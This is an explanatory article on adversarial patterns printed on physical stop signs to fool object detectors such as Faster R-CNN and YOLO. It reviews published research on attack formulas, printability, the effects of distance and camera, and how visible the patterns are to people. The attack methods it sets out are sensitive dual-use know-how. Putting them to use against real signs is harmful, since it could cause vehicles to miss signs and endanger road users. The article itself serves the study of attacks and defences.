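# How visible adversarial perturbations on physical road signs are, and how the scene behind a sign changes the answer

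## Printed adversarial stop signs and what it means to notice them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an object or image, computed to make a vision model give a wrong answer. In an image file, the change can be too small for anyone to see. A camera in a moving car films a real road sign from changing distances, and the printed changes that have worked under these conditions are mostly easy to see. Researchers disagree about how easy, and the disagreement is harder to settle because they use words like "subtle" and "conspicuous" for different things.

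Most of the experiments use stop signs. A stop sign is flat, so anyone with a large printer can reproduce its face at full size, and a car that fails to detect one may not stop.

### The sign in front of the tree

Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, tried to make a stop sign that Faster R-CNN, a standard model for finding objects in photographs, would miss. They computed three patterns, printed each as a complete stop-sign face, stuck it over a real sign 30 inches across, and drove past with a camera running. All three patterns had reliably fooled the model when the researchers pasted them into video digitally. In the drive-by sequences they published, Faster R-CNN easily found two of the printed signs. It missed the third, which had a much more extreme pattern and, in that sequence, a tree behind it.

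They wrote that the miss "may be the result of poor texture contrast against the tree". They added that they had not used this footage to compute the pattern, so it had at least carried over to a new scene.

Four months later, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) presented their own printed attack on Faster R-CNN in *ShapeShifter*. They objected that the earlier attack's perturbation was very large and that its poor contrast with the background made the sign "hard to see even by human".

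This objection is serious if it is right. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* that a gap between human and model perception distinguishes an adversarial attack. If drivers would have missed the sign too, there is no gap, and the sign in front of the tree is closer to ordinary camouflage. But Chen and colleagues cited no test with human viewers, and Lu and colleagues had not run one. Chen and colleagues also did not mention that the extreme sign had stood against open sky as well, where Faster R-CNN detected it in a larger share of frames.

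Chen and colleagues object that the earlier sign is hard to see, but later in the same paper they describe it as "visually more conspicuous" than theirs. Both can be true only if one phrase is about the sign and the other about the pattern on it.

### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier assigns one label to an image, which in road-sign research is usually a cropped picture of a sign. A detector takes a whole scene, draws boxes around the objects it finds and labels each box. A car needs a detector because it has to find the signs in a scene before it can identify them.

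In July 2017, Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth reported in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that printed stop signs failed as attacks. As a car approached, the model identified the sign correctly in most video frames, however easy or hard the perturbation was to see. Later that month, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues published a reply of sorts, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. Using a method called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), they made a classifier classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 test photographs. The classifier distinguished 17 kinds of US sign and received each one as a crop of 32 by 32 pixels.

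The Illinois group then ran two detectors on the RP2 team's own pictures and videos. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, October 2017) reported that both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The group argued that close cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle before the sign reaches the classifier. A detector has to place its own boxes and does so imprecisely, so a pattern must keep working as the box shifts. Two months later, three of the Illinois researchers had a sign that could fool a detector, the one in front of the tree.

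Of the two detectors in these experiments, Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one, while YOLO makes a single pass over the whole picture. YOLO's second version divides the picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in all (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*). To hide a stop sign, an attacker has to keep the stop-sign score low in every box. Lu and colleagues point out that pixels outside a box can also affect its label in YOLO, which is one way a tree behind a sign could change what the model detects.

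Every detection comes with a confidence score, and the detector discards those below a threshold. The default threshold is 25% in YOLOv2. Chen and colleagues used 30% for Faster R-CNN instead of the software's default of 50%. This made their attack harder, because stop signs that scored between 30% and 50% still counted as detected. Since "undetected" only means that the score fell below the chosen threshold, figures from teams that used different thresholds may not be comparable.

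Papers on adversarial signs often report a detection rate, which is the share of frames in which the detector finds the sign and labels it correctly, and an attack success rate, which is the share of test images in which the model errs as the attacker intended. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular error. For example, Chen and colleagues designed one stop sign to be detected as a person and another as a sports ball. In an untargeted attack, any error counts, including failure to detect the sign.

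The signs in the tree dispute were made with white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's structure and weights and can calculate how each change to the picture would alter the output. An attack without that access is called a black-box attack.

A pattern can also be put on a sign in two ways: as a poster, which is a printed sign face that covers the whole of the old one, or as a sticker, which covers only part of a real sign. The sign in front of the tree was a poster. Stickers can be very plain. In *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025), a single well-placed black or white sticker made a classifier give a wrong label with up to 90% confidence. The experiment used Street View images, and no real sign was altered.

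### The attack as a formula

Nearly all of these attacks solve some version of one problem:

$$\min_{T}\;\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(s_i \oplus T)\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\lVert T-T_0\rVert^2$$

Here $T$ is the sign face the attacker is designing, and $T_0$ is an ordinary stop sign's face. Each $s_i$ is one of $N$ scenes, and $s_i \oplus T$ is that scene with the new face pasted in at the right size, angle and brightness. The model is $f$. The loss $L$ falls as the model's answer gets closer to the error the attacker wants. Lu and colleagues used the highest stop-sign score in any box as the loss. Chen and colleagues used the error relative to their target label, averaged over all of Faster R-CNN's proposed regions.

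The remaining term, the distance penalty, adds up the squared pixel differences between the new sign face and the ordinary one, then multiplies the total by a weight, $\lambda$ (some papers write $c$). A smaller weight allows a stronger and more visible change to the sign.

The computer starts from the ordinary sign face, calculates which way to adjust each pixel to lower the total, makes a tiny change and repeats. Lu and colleagues changed each colour value by the smallest possible step in each round, and usually needed hundreds or thousands of rounds. They made three signs using different settings. For the first, they used no distance penalty and stopped once the pattern fooled the detector in 90% of a separate set of images. For the second, they added the penalty and kept the same stopping rule. For the extreme sign, they kept the penalty but ran a large fixed number of rounds, so a distance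 penalty doesn't guarantee an inconspicuous sign.

Evtimov and colleagues add a mask that confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, which is how they get stickers. They also add a term that discourages colours a printer cannot reproduce.

A given value of $\lambda$ does not correspond to a fixed level of visibility. Chen and colleagues made a strong and a mild version of each sign, and $\lambda = 0.005$ gave the mild version of the sports-ball sign but the strong version of the person sign. The distance itself is also a poor guide to what people see. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, which hardly anyone would notice even though the measured distance is large for most images.

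The formula uses the scenes only to average over them. Its distance penalty compares one sign face with another, and no term measures whether a person could pick the sign out from what is behind it. An optimiser could therefore make the sign harder to find among leaves without any extra penalty for doing so.

### Noticeable, suspicious, recognisable

Gilmer and colleagues complain that security papers on adversarial examples rarely state what the attacker has to get past a human being. They distinguish changes that nobody can detect, changes that may be obvious as long as the content survives, and inputs that only have to look like something real. For road signs, this leads to three judgements. A sign is noticeable if it looks altered, suspicious if it looks as though someone tampered with it on purpose to cause trouble, and recognisable if people still read it as a stop sign.

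An attacker would ideally want a sign that is still recognisable as a stop sign but not noticeably altered. The nearest candidate is the RP2 poster with a faint pattern over its whole face, which Evtimov and colleagues call "noticeable only to very careful observers". This was a guess, as they leave user studies to future work in a footnote. Lu and colleagues thought the poster looked like a faded stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues judged the RP2 stop signs in general "far from subtle", while *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017), a post on the security blog Schneier on Security, called the sticker changes subtle. None of these judgements is based on measurements, so there is little reason to prefer one to another.

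People notice the changes to other signs but dismiss them. One RP2 sticker set spelled out "LOVE HATE" across a stop sign like graffiti, and another consisted of two black and two white rectangles. According to *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019), most people would take stickers on a stop sign for vandalism. Vandalism is also deliberate, but people don't usually suspect that it is aimed at a car's software. People can dismiss imitation damage too. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), 32 people rated signs with computer-generated wear nearly as realistic as photographs of real signs.

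Chen and colleagues describe the patterns on their printed stop signs as overt. They expect that a person would probably notice the patterns and that a trained person might even guess their purpose, but that both would still recognise it as a stop sign. To keep the sign readable, they changed only the red and left the white lettering alone. Wu and colleagues go further and say that any printed poster over a stop sign "would look highly suspicious", which is hard to reconcile with the RP2 team's hopes for its own posters.

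The last group is signs that people notice and can no longer read. Chen and colleagues produced such signs when they used a very small weight and let the computer change the lettering too. A model that fails to detect a stop sign in such an object has not made much of a mistake.

The best evidence on whether people keep these judgements separate comes from a related problem, objects that a model mistakes for road signs. Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether an image contained a real sign and, separately, whether it was likely to appear in daily life. The share who saw a real sign was 21% both for the team's own images, which borrow from street art and logos, and for images from an older method that sets each pixel separately. But 41% found the team's images plausible in daily life, against 12% for the older ones. This suggests that people do separate the two judgements, although "likely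 to appear in daily life" is only a stand-in for "not suspicious", and the percentages do not carry over to altered stop signs.

All three judgements also depend on the viewer. Gilmer and colleagues note that how long someone has to look and whether they are looking for differences affect what they find. A driver and a road inspector may therefore disagree about the same sign.

### Two things called background

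The word "background" is ambiguous. It can mean the face of the sign, on which the pattern lies, or whatever appears behind and beside the sign from the viewer's or camera's position.

Evtimov and colleagues observe that perturbations are harder to hide in simple objects such as road signs than in the complex images that others had used. A busy texture can hide a pattern, an effect vision scientists call contrast masking, but a stop sign has only flat areas of red and white. Evtimov and colleagues also point out that earlier methods altered the whole photograph, including the scenery behind the sign. On a street, an attacker can alter only the sign's face, because the scenery changes as the viewer moves and a sheet of printed scenery around the sign would be very conspicuous.

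A sign's background texture contrast is the difference in brightness, colour and fine pattern between the sign and its surroundings. Lu and colleagues classed trees as low contrast and sky as high. This contrast affects the sign's conspicuity, which is how likely people are to notice it at all. In some settings, contrast works against attackers. *Distillation-Enhanced Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that adversarial patches are often easy to spot because their colours stand out from the environment. But a stop sign is supposed to stand out, so an attacker who wants people to keep seeing it cannot simply remove the contrast.

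This explains the two remarks about the sign in front of the tree. A pattern strong enough to break up the sign's red face is easy to notice from nearby, but it may also disrupt the plain block of red that makes the sign stand out from the leaves. A driver who never spots the sign against the tree won't ask whether it looks altered.

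## Why a printed perturbation has to be large

An attacker editing an image file can set every pixel value that the model receives, but an attacker altering a real road sign controls only the ink on it. Light, distance, the lens, the sensor, the camera's software and the detector's resizing each remove or distort part of the pattern before it reaches the model.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio made an early measurement of this loss in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They altered photographs of everyday objects, printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped pictures to a classifier. They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of successful attacks that stop working after a change such as printing and photographing.

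One method moved every colour value up or down by the same amount. Printing and photographing undid 5% of these attacks when the shift was 16 levels out of 255, and about half when it was 2 levels. Another method adjusted the pixels in many small steps towards an unlikely label, which gave subtler patterns. Printing and photographing undid 87.5% of those attacks, even when the method could move each value by up to 16 levels. These figures cover only attacks that had fooled the classifier with high confidence beforehand. The test conditions were also easier than those on a road, since the phone pointed straight at the page under indoor light and software straightened the picture afterwards.

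### What the printer changes

A printer can reproduce only some of the colours a screen can show. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera measured this shortfall for one printer in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), while designing decals to hide vehicles from drones. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours. The printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than the requested ones, and the median colour error was 14.4 on a scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible.

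A printer replaces a colour outside its range with one on the edge of that range, so two reds that differ in the file can print as the same red. A faint pattern made of such differences is lost in printing.

Attackers therefore try to keep the pattern within colours that will print. The usual tool is the non-printability score, which Mahmood Sharif and colleagues introduced in 2016 for printed eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, a later version of the RP2 paper, give it as

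$$\mathrm{NPS}=\sum_{\hat p\in R(\delta)}\;\prod_{p'\in P}\lvert \hat p-p'\rvert$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $R(\delta)$ is the set of distinct colours in it and $P$ is a list of printable colours. For each colour in the perturbation, the computer multiplies together that colour's distances from every colour on the list and adds the product to the score. If the colour is on the list, one of the distances is zero and so is the product. Suppose the printable colours are black (0), mid-grey (0.5) and white (1). Mid-grey adds nothing to the score, while a darker grey of 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.042. RP2 uses this score to discourage unprintable colours.

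The score is crude because it multiplies over the whole list, so adding a distant colour changes the penalty for every colour not on the list. Shrestha and colleagues also point out that researchers typically use a generic list instead of measuring their own printer. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) still uses the score, but adds a penalty on abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels. This penalty pushes the pattern towards larger, smoother shapes.

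Limiting the colours does not necessarily weaken an attack designed with that limit in mind. Shrestha and colleagues designed two decals with identical settings, except that one could use only the colours they had measured. The restricted decal did better against three of six models that label every pixel of a picture as vehicle, road and so on, but worse against two of four detectors. The printer is therefore a poor explanation for why road-sign patterns have to be so large, and most of the explanation is what happens between the sign and the model.

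### What distance does to a small detail

A camera that spreads 1,920 pixels evenly across a 60-degree view has 32 pixels per degree. A stop sign 30 inches (76 cm) wide spans about 3.6 degrees, or 115 pixels, at 40 feet and 0.7 degrees, or 23 pixels, at 200 feet. (A lens that keeps straight lines straight puts slightly fewer pixels in the middle of the view, so the sign would span about 104 and 21 pixels.) A detail 1 cm across on the sign therefore covers about 1.5 pixels at 40 feet and 0.3 at 200 feet.

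Each pixel records roughly the average of the light that falls on it. At 200 feet, a 1 cm square fills only about 9% of a pixel (0.3 × 0.3). To shift that pixel by 10 levels out of 255, the square would have to differ from the surrounding red by about 110 levels, which anyone standing near the sign would see. If neighbouring squares are alternately lighter and darker, they cancel out and the pixel stays plain red. An attacker can change what the camera records by making each square differ much more from the red around it, or by making many neighbouring squares lighter or darker together. Both make the pattern easier to see from nearby.

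The same arithmetic applies to any printed pattern. Shrestha and colleagues write it as

$$\rho=\frac{Rg}{s}$$

where $R$ is the number of cells across the design, $s$ is its printed width and $g$ is the width of the surface that one pixel covers. The result, $\rho$, is the number of cells that fall across one pixel. Their decals had 256 cells across 2 metres and each pixel covered 5.6 cm, so about seven cells fell across each pixel. They blurred the design accordingly during the optimisation, so that it could not depend on detail the camera would lose. Distance still cost them most of the effect. In simulation, one decal's attack success rate fell from 69% when the camera was 19 to 30 metres up to 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

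A sign seen at an angle also shows less detail, because it spans fewer pixels horizontally. At 60 degrees off centre, it appears half as wide as it does head-on.

### Light, sensor and software

Changes in lighting do less damage to a perturbation than blur, noise or compression. Kurakin and colleagues applied several changes to their altered images on a computer, one at a time. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the attacks from their two simpler methods and fewer than 20% from the subtlest one. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the subtler attacks. Brightening a whole picture keeps the shape of the pattern, while blur and compression remove the fine detail in subtle patterns.

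Every camera adds noise. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) photographed an unchanging laboratory scene every 30 seconds with a phone, a dash camera and a stereo camera. On average, 78% of the pixels differed from one photograph to the next, and the largest difference in each pair averaged 75 levels. A pattern that depends on changing pixels by exactly two levels is unlikely to survive this noise. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that the camera sets a physical limit on how imperceptible a perturbation can be. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) likewise explains that attacks on detectors need large perturbations so that the camera can capture them.

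An image signal processor turns the sensor's raw readings into a finished image before it reaches a model. According to *All You Need is RAW* (2021), the components of hardware processors are proprietary, and users don't know how they behave. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) reports that different processors turned the same altered raw image into images with different perturbations. Relying on a finely tuned perturbation is therefore risky for an attacker who doesn't know which camera will pass the sign.

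The detector may then shrink the picture. The version of YOLO described in Lu and colleagues' October 2017 note works on an image of 448 by 448 pixels. Shrinking the frame in the example to that width leaves the sign about 27 pixels wide at 40 feet and 5 at 200 feet. At 5 pixels the detector may well miss an ordinary sign too, so the attacker mainly needs to fool it at shorter distances. Faster R-CNN also converts the features of each proposed region to a fixed size before labelling the region. In their December paper, Lu and colleagues suspected that this step also disrupts adversarial patterns.

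### Two warnings from 2017

The two notes the Illinois group published in 2017 were early evidence of how much these steps matter. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* computed patterns against YOLO, printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the paper signs were small, these distances corresponded to a few metres from a real sign.

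The pattern that worked best from close up lost nearly all its effect at 1.5 metres. At half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of ordinary printed signs and 29% of the altered ones. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the ordinary signs and 27% of the altered ones. The researchers had allowed changes of around 51 levels out of 255, which they considered very large, and reported that smaller changes did even worse in the physical world.

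The patterns computed against a classifier were coarser, and one type worked better from farther away. It cut YOLO's detection rate from 67% to 47% at half a metre and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. The test used only 30 signs, but the result fits the arithmetic above, because coarse shapes survive a loss of resolution that wipes out fine ones.

This note showed that patterns designed for a single picture seldom work when the view changes. It could not rule out a pattern that does, because the researchers had not designed theirs for other views. They also admit that they wasted effort by trying to change everything YOLO outputs, including box coordinates.

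The RP2 signs in the October note were a harder test, since their makers had designed them for many distances and angles. Detectors still found them, and Lu and colleagues suggest that resolution is part of the reason. Each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many as the RP2 classifier received, so an attacker probably has to change more pixels to alter the prediction. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical attack on a detector, not that detectors were immune. Eykholt and colleagues agreed in their 2018 paper on detectors that the original RP2 perturbations were insufficient, and they had to modify the method before their posters and stickers worked.

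### Designing for many views at once

The standard way to make a pattern survive is to simulate the losses while computing it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call this expectation over transformation. In the notation of the earlier formula, they solve

$$\max_{T}\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim V}\Big[\log P\big(y^{*}\mid v(T)\big)-\lambda\, d\big(v(T),v(T_0)\big)\Big]$$

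where $V$ is a range of possible views, $v(T)$ is the altered object as it would appear in one of them and $y^{*}$ is the label the attacker wants. At each step the computer draws a new random set of views and adjusts the pattern to do better on average across them. The distance $d$ compares the two simulated pictures instead of the two flat designs, so the penalty applies to what the camera would receive.

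"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes a 3D-printed turtle, made using this method, that a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. To allow for printing and lighting, the design process simulated brightness from half to double and errors of up to 30% in each colour channel.

Athalye and colleagues write that a perturbation generally has to be larger to work across a wider range of views. Their flat images, which had to survive modest rotation and rescaling, needed an average change of 0.000056 per pixel on their colour scale. Their simulated 3D objects, which had to work from every side, needed 0.0059, about a hundred times as much. The objects and settings differed too, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much the extra views add to the perturbation.

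A simplified calculation shows why a perturbation has to be larger when it must work from many views. For a small change $\delta$, the model's score in view $i$ changes by about $g_i\cdot\delta$, where the gradient $g_i$ lists how strongly each part of the pattern affects the score. With one view, the attacker can match every part of the change to the gradient, so thousands of tiny effects add up. With $N$ views, the attacker changes the average score most by following the average gradient. If the gradients were unrelated, their average would be shorter by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, and the change would have to be $\sqrt{N}$ times larger for the same average effect. For 60 views, that is nearly eight times. Real views of one sign have a lot in common, so the actual increase should be smaller, but the parts of the gradients specific to one view still cancel out in the average.

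Road signs also need a wider range of views than most of these experiments covered. Athalye and colleagues varied the scale of their flat images between 0.9 and 1.4, whereas a sign becomes five times as large in the picture as a car goes from 200 feet to 40. They warn that a pattern isn't guaranteed to work outside the chosen range, and that no pattern will work if the range is too wide. But they expect that more faithful printing, or a better model of the printer, would have allowed smaller perturbations.

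### One picture against 22 videos

Lu and colleagues at Illinois compared the two situations in the paper that includes the sign in front of the tree. In a single photograph, tiny changes were enough to make Faster R-CNN miss a stop sign. Slightly different small changes, confined to the sign itself, made the model label it a vase.

They then looked for one pattern that would work everywhere. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five varied frames from each video. They used 12 videos to compute the pattern, five to decide when to stop and five to test the result. In every frame they marked the eight corners of the sign by hand so the computer could paste a flat design into the picture, and they matched the design's brightness to the sign's average brightness in that frame. The computer calculated the useful changes for each frame, mapped them back onto the flat design and averaged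 them.

The resulting patterns worked on new videos, but they changed the sign drastically. The researchers found that adding the distance penalty "greatly changes the pattern of the perturbations" but does not make them small. They do not say how many penalty weights they tried, so a larger weight might have given a fainter pattern that fooled the model less often.

Their experiment with faces is better evidence that the perturbation had to be large, because they tried several sizes. They computed perturbations from 60 frames of one person's face. A small perturbation hid the face from a Faster R-CNN face detector in all 60 frames, but the detector still found it in 16 of 20 test frames. With a large perturbation, the detector found the face in only one of the 20. The small perturbation had overfit the frames used to compute it.

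Shrestha and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026. When they fitted a separate decal to each of 24 simulated pictures, it succeeded on all of them, even with only printable colours and coarse shapes. A single printable decal for every vehicle and view succeeded on 42% of the same pictures. Removing the printing restrictions raised that only to 58%, so requiring one decal to work everywhere reduced success more than requiring it to be printable.

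### The filter test

Lu and colleagues also tried to remove their patterns with two simple filters. One halved the picture's resolution and then scaled the picture back to its original size. The other smoothed away fine variations. The table gives the number of attacked pictures in which Faster R-CNN found the stop sign.

| Pattern | No filter | Resolution halved and restored | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
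| Fitted to a single image | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| First sign, many views | 1 of 110 | 8 of 110 | 8 of 110 |
| Second sign, many views | 10 of 110 | 18 of 110 | 9 of 110 |
| Extreme sign, many views | 1 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

Halving the resolution restored detection in every single-image case, but for the first multi-view sign it raised the number of detections only from 1 to 8 out of 110. Filters also made little difference to the printed signs. The model detected the first printed sign in 121 of 185 frames before the resolution filter and in 118 after it.

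The researchers hypothesize that tiny perturbations work by "numerical accumulation", in which many small changes add up inside the network and any disturbance disrupts the total, and that large ones work by "pattern recognition", in which the network responds to their shapes much as it responds to the shapes of real objects. They did not test this by looking inside the network.

A simpler explanation would also account for the table. Halving a picture's resolution loses about as much detail as doubling the distance to the sign. The multi-view patterns had to work on frames taken near and far, so the optimisation had already discarded the detail that halving the resolution removes. This explanation would hold whether or not the network processes the two kinds of pattern differently.

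Surviving a filter is also easier than surviving a printer and a road, as the first two signs' poor results in the drive-by test showed. When the researchers analysed which conditions predicted success, the choice of detector mattered most, followed by whether the attack was digital or physical and then by the size of the sign in the picture. (What stood behind the sign affected the results as well.)

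### What survives printing in recent tests

Biton and colleagues measured how much printing weakens a patch, using five objects, including a stop sign. They computed patches against YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN and printed them on an industrial printer that costs about $35,000. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the patch pasted in digitally, and 0.90 with the same patch printed. For the stop sign, YOLOv3's confidence was 1.00 without a patch, 0.82 with the digital patch, and 0.99 with the printed one, although the camera was only half a metre away.

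They blame colour errors and camera noise, and report that 99% of pixels differed between the digital and printed versions of a patch. That figure makes the mismatch look worse than it is, because it counts a difference of any size, and most pixels also differed between two photographs of an unchanged scene. The largest differences, which averaged 221 levels for the printed patches and 75 for the unchanged scene, are more informative.

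The patches came from a standard software library with its default settings, so these results mostly measure how much effectiveness an attack loses when nobody adapts it to printing. Biton and colleagues got better results, under some conditions, by projecting the pattern onto the object and adjusting it using live camera images. This eliminated printing and let the optimisation respond to the actual light and camera. By the usual distance measures, though, the projected perturbations were larger than the printed ones.

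Some researchers report much smaller losses. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), patches computed against two detectors at once kept their effect after being printed, photographed and placed in real scenes. Printing can also change which design works best. Woo and Lee found that strips laid around a car worked best in digital tests, but a patch on its roof worked best once printed because the camera could see it more consistently.

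Printing alone can also make an object harder to detect. In the July 2017 drive-by test, YOLO detected printed signs later than real ones, even without an adversarial pattern. The researchers attributed this to the printed signs being smaller, blurrier and less reflective. A fair test therefore needs an ordinary printed sign for comparison. Shrestha and colleagues made such a comparison in simulation and found that an ordinary decal of the same size accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the apparent attack success rate against detectors.

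They also printed their decal and photographed it on two model vehicles. None of the 21 attacks within the simulated range of heights succeeded. With so few pictures, the true success rate could be as high as 13%, and the simulation had predicted 12%, so the test cannot show that printing weakened the decal. The only successful attack was photographed from closer than the simulated range.

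## Why a stop sign's plain face hides so little

An adversarial pattern needs broad shapes and large changes of colour to survive printing and distance. People might still overlook it on a surface that already has broad shapes, such as a mural. A stop sign has white letters and a white border on flat red, and experiments in vision science show fairly well how little that hides.

### Measuring contrast

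Contrast is a difference in brightness relative to a reference level. Peli (1990), in *Contrast in complex images*, reviews the common definitions. For a small uniform patch on a large uniform ground, researchers use Weber contrast:

$$C_W=\frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

Here $L$ is the luminance of the ground (the amount of light it sends towards the viewer), and $\Delta L$ is the difference in luminance between the patch and the ground. If the white letters on a sign reflect eight times as much light as the red, their Weber contrast is 7. A blotch 3% brighter than the red around it has a Weber contrast of 0.03.

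A texture has no single patch and no single ground, so the usual measure is root-mean-square (RMS) contrast. This is the standard deviation of the pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$C_{\mathrm{rms}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

where $x_i$ is the value of one of $n$ pixels and $\bar x$ is their average.

RMS contrast is misleading when calculated over a whole stop sign. If white covers a fifth of the face and has a value of 0.9, and the red has a value of 0.3, the RMS contrast is 0.24, which a photograph of a crowded street might also have. But most of the sign is plain red, and a patch of plain red has an RMS contrast of zero. Peli points out that RMS contrast ignores where in an image the contrast lies and how fine the detail is, and proposes calculating contrast separately for each point and each scale of detail.

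### Contrast masking

Legge and Foley (1980), in *Contrast masking in human vision*, measured how much a visible pattern interferes with seeing a fainter one. Three practised observers saw two images on a screen, each for a fifth of a second. Both contained the same vertical stripes, called the mask, and the observer had to say which one also contained a second set of stripes. The added stripes became fainter after three correct answers and stronger after a mistake, until the procedure settled on the detection threshold, the contrast at which people were right 79% of the time.

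The added stripes repeated twice per degree of the visual field. On a sign 40 feet away, each light or dark stripe would be about 5 cm wide. Contrast here means Michelson contrast, the difference between the stripes' lightest and darkest luminance divided by their sum.

For masks with a contrast of 3.2% or more, the thresholds fitted a simple formula:

$$C_t=\big[k(f)\,C\big]^{0.62}$$

$C$ is the contrast of the mask, $C_t$ is the threshold for the added stripes, and $k(f)$ depends on the spacing of the mask's stripes. The table gives thresholds for a mask whose stripes had the same spacing as the added ones. The thresholds for mask contrasts of 3.2% and above come from the formula.

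| Contrast of the mask | Contrast needed to see the added stripes |
|---|---|
| No mask | 0.3% |
| 0.4% | 0.12% |
| 3.2% | 0.9% |
| 12.8% | 2.1% |
| 51.2% | 4.9% |

A contrast of 2% is almost seven times the threshold for seeing a pattern on a blank screen, but less than half the threshold on the strongest mask.

Legge and Foley explain this with a model in which the visual response to contrast rises steeply at first and then flattens out:

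$$F(r)=\frac{45\,r^{2.4}}{r^{2}+0.0075^{2}}$$

When the mask and the added stripes match, $r$ is the total contrast. Adding 0.5% contrast raises the response by about 1.7 units on a blank screen, but by only 0.2 units on stripes that already have 25.6% contrast. The smaller increase is hard to distinguish from the model's random noise of 1 unit.

The table also shows that a very faint mask makes the added stripes easier to see. A slight grain in a sign's surface might therefore give an attacker no cover, although this effect is strong only when the mask and the stripes are very similar in scale.

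Scale matters for strong masks too. The masking effect fell to half its maximum when the mask's stripes were either about 1.7 times or half as wide as the added ones. This makes an attack harder to hide, because the patterns that can still be made out at a distance are coarse, and a fine speckle would barely hide them. The only coarse structure on a stop sign is its lettering and border.

At these thresholds, even very small changes can be visible on a flat surface. On an ordinary display, luminance is roughly proportional to the pixel value raised to the power 2.2. Broad stripes alternating between levels 150 and 151 out of 255 would therefore have a contrast of about 0.7%, more than twice the threshold without a mask. An increase of 51 levels, the size of change the Illinois group tried in July 2017, would make a surface at level 150 about 90% brighter.

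These thresholds come from practised observers watching for faint stripes on a steady screen, so they are close to the best that people can do. Drivers will miss patterns well above threshold. The ratio between the thresholds for plain and textured surfaces is probably more useful for judging signs than the thresholds themselves.

### Masking in photographs

Later experiments replaced the mask with pieces of real scenes. Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler (2023), in *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images*, summarise earlier work from their laboratory that gave a strikingly simple rule:

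$$a_t\;\propto\; L\times C\times S$$

The threshold $a_t$ is the lowest strength at which a striped target is visible. It rises in proportion to the background's luminance $L$, its RMS contrast $C$, and the similarity $S$ between the target and the background in the scale and direction of their detail. The rule can't hold for a perfectly flat surface, where it would give a threshold of zero, but it matches the striped-mask experiments on which surfaces hide the least.

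The same laboratory found that uneven backgrounds hide targets less well than even ones. When two backgrounds had the same overall luminance, contrast and similarity, people found the target more easily on the one whose luminance and contrast varied more within the target area. A stop sign is extremely uneven, with bold letters next to blank red. The parts of a pattern that lie on the blank areas will stand out however well the letters hide the rest.

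Zhang and colleagues showed three people grey patches of natural scenes for a quarter of a second and asked whether a small set of stripes was present. The stripes were easier to see when their light and dark parts lined up with light and dark parts of the scene. *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images* also reports that people detected targets better when the targets were aligned with the structure of the picture. This is probably because a pattern aligned with an edge adds to the edge's contrast. The edge of a letter therefore hides some changes better than others, and darkening the red along a white letter may make the edge bolder.

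Local texture is only a rough guide to what people will miss. In *Local masking in natural images*, Alam, Vilankar and colleagues (2014) mapped detection thresholds across 30 photographs. Sharpness correlated with the thresholds at 0.7, but no other simple feature they tested exceeded 0.52. A model of contrast gain control, in which activity from the surrounding pattern dampens the response to each detail, reached an average correlation of 0.79.

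Most of this work concerns brightness, but many printed perturbations also change colour. *Masking in chrominance channels of natural images* measured the smallest visible changes in two colour channels. These thresholds were higher where the picture had more variance and more edges, so texture hides colour changes too. A uniform red surface has no texture to hide changes in either brightness or colour.

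### Equal distances, unequal visibility

Most attacks measure the size of a perturbation without reference to any of this. The two usual measures are

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel $i$. The L2 distance combines all the changes, and its square is the distance penalty in the attack formula given earlier. The L∞ distance is the largest single change. Neither depends on the original picture.

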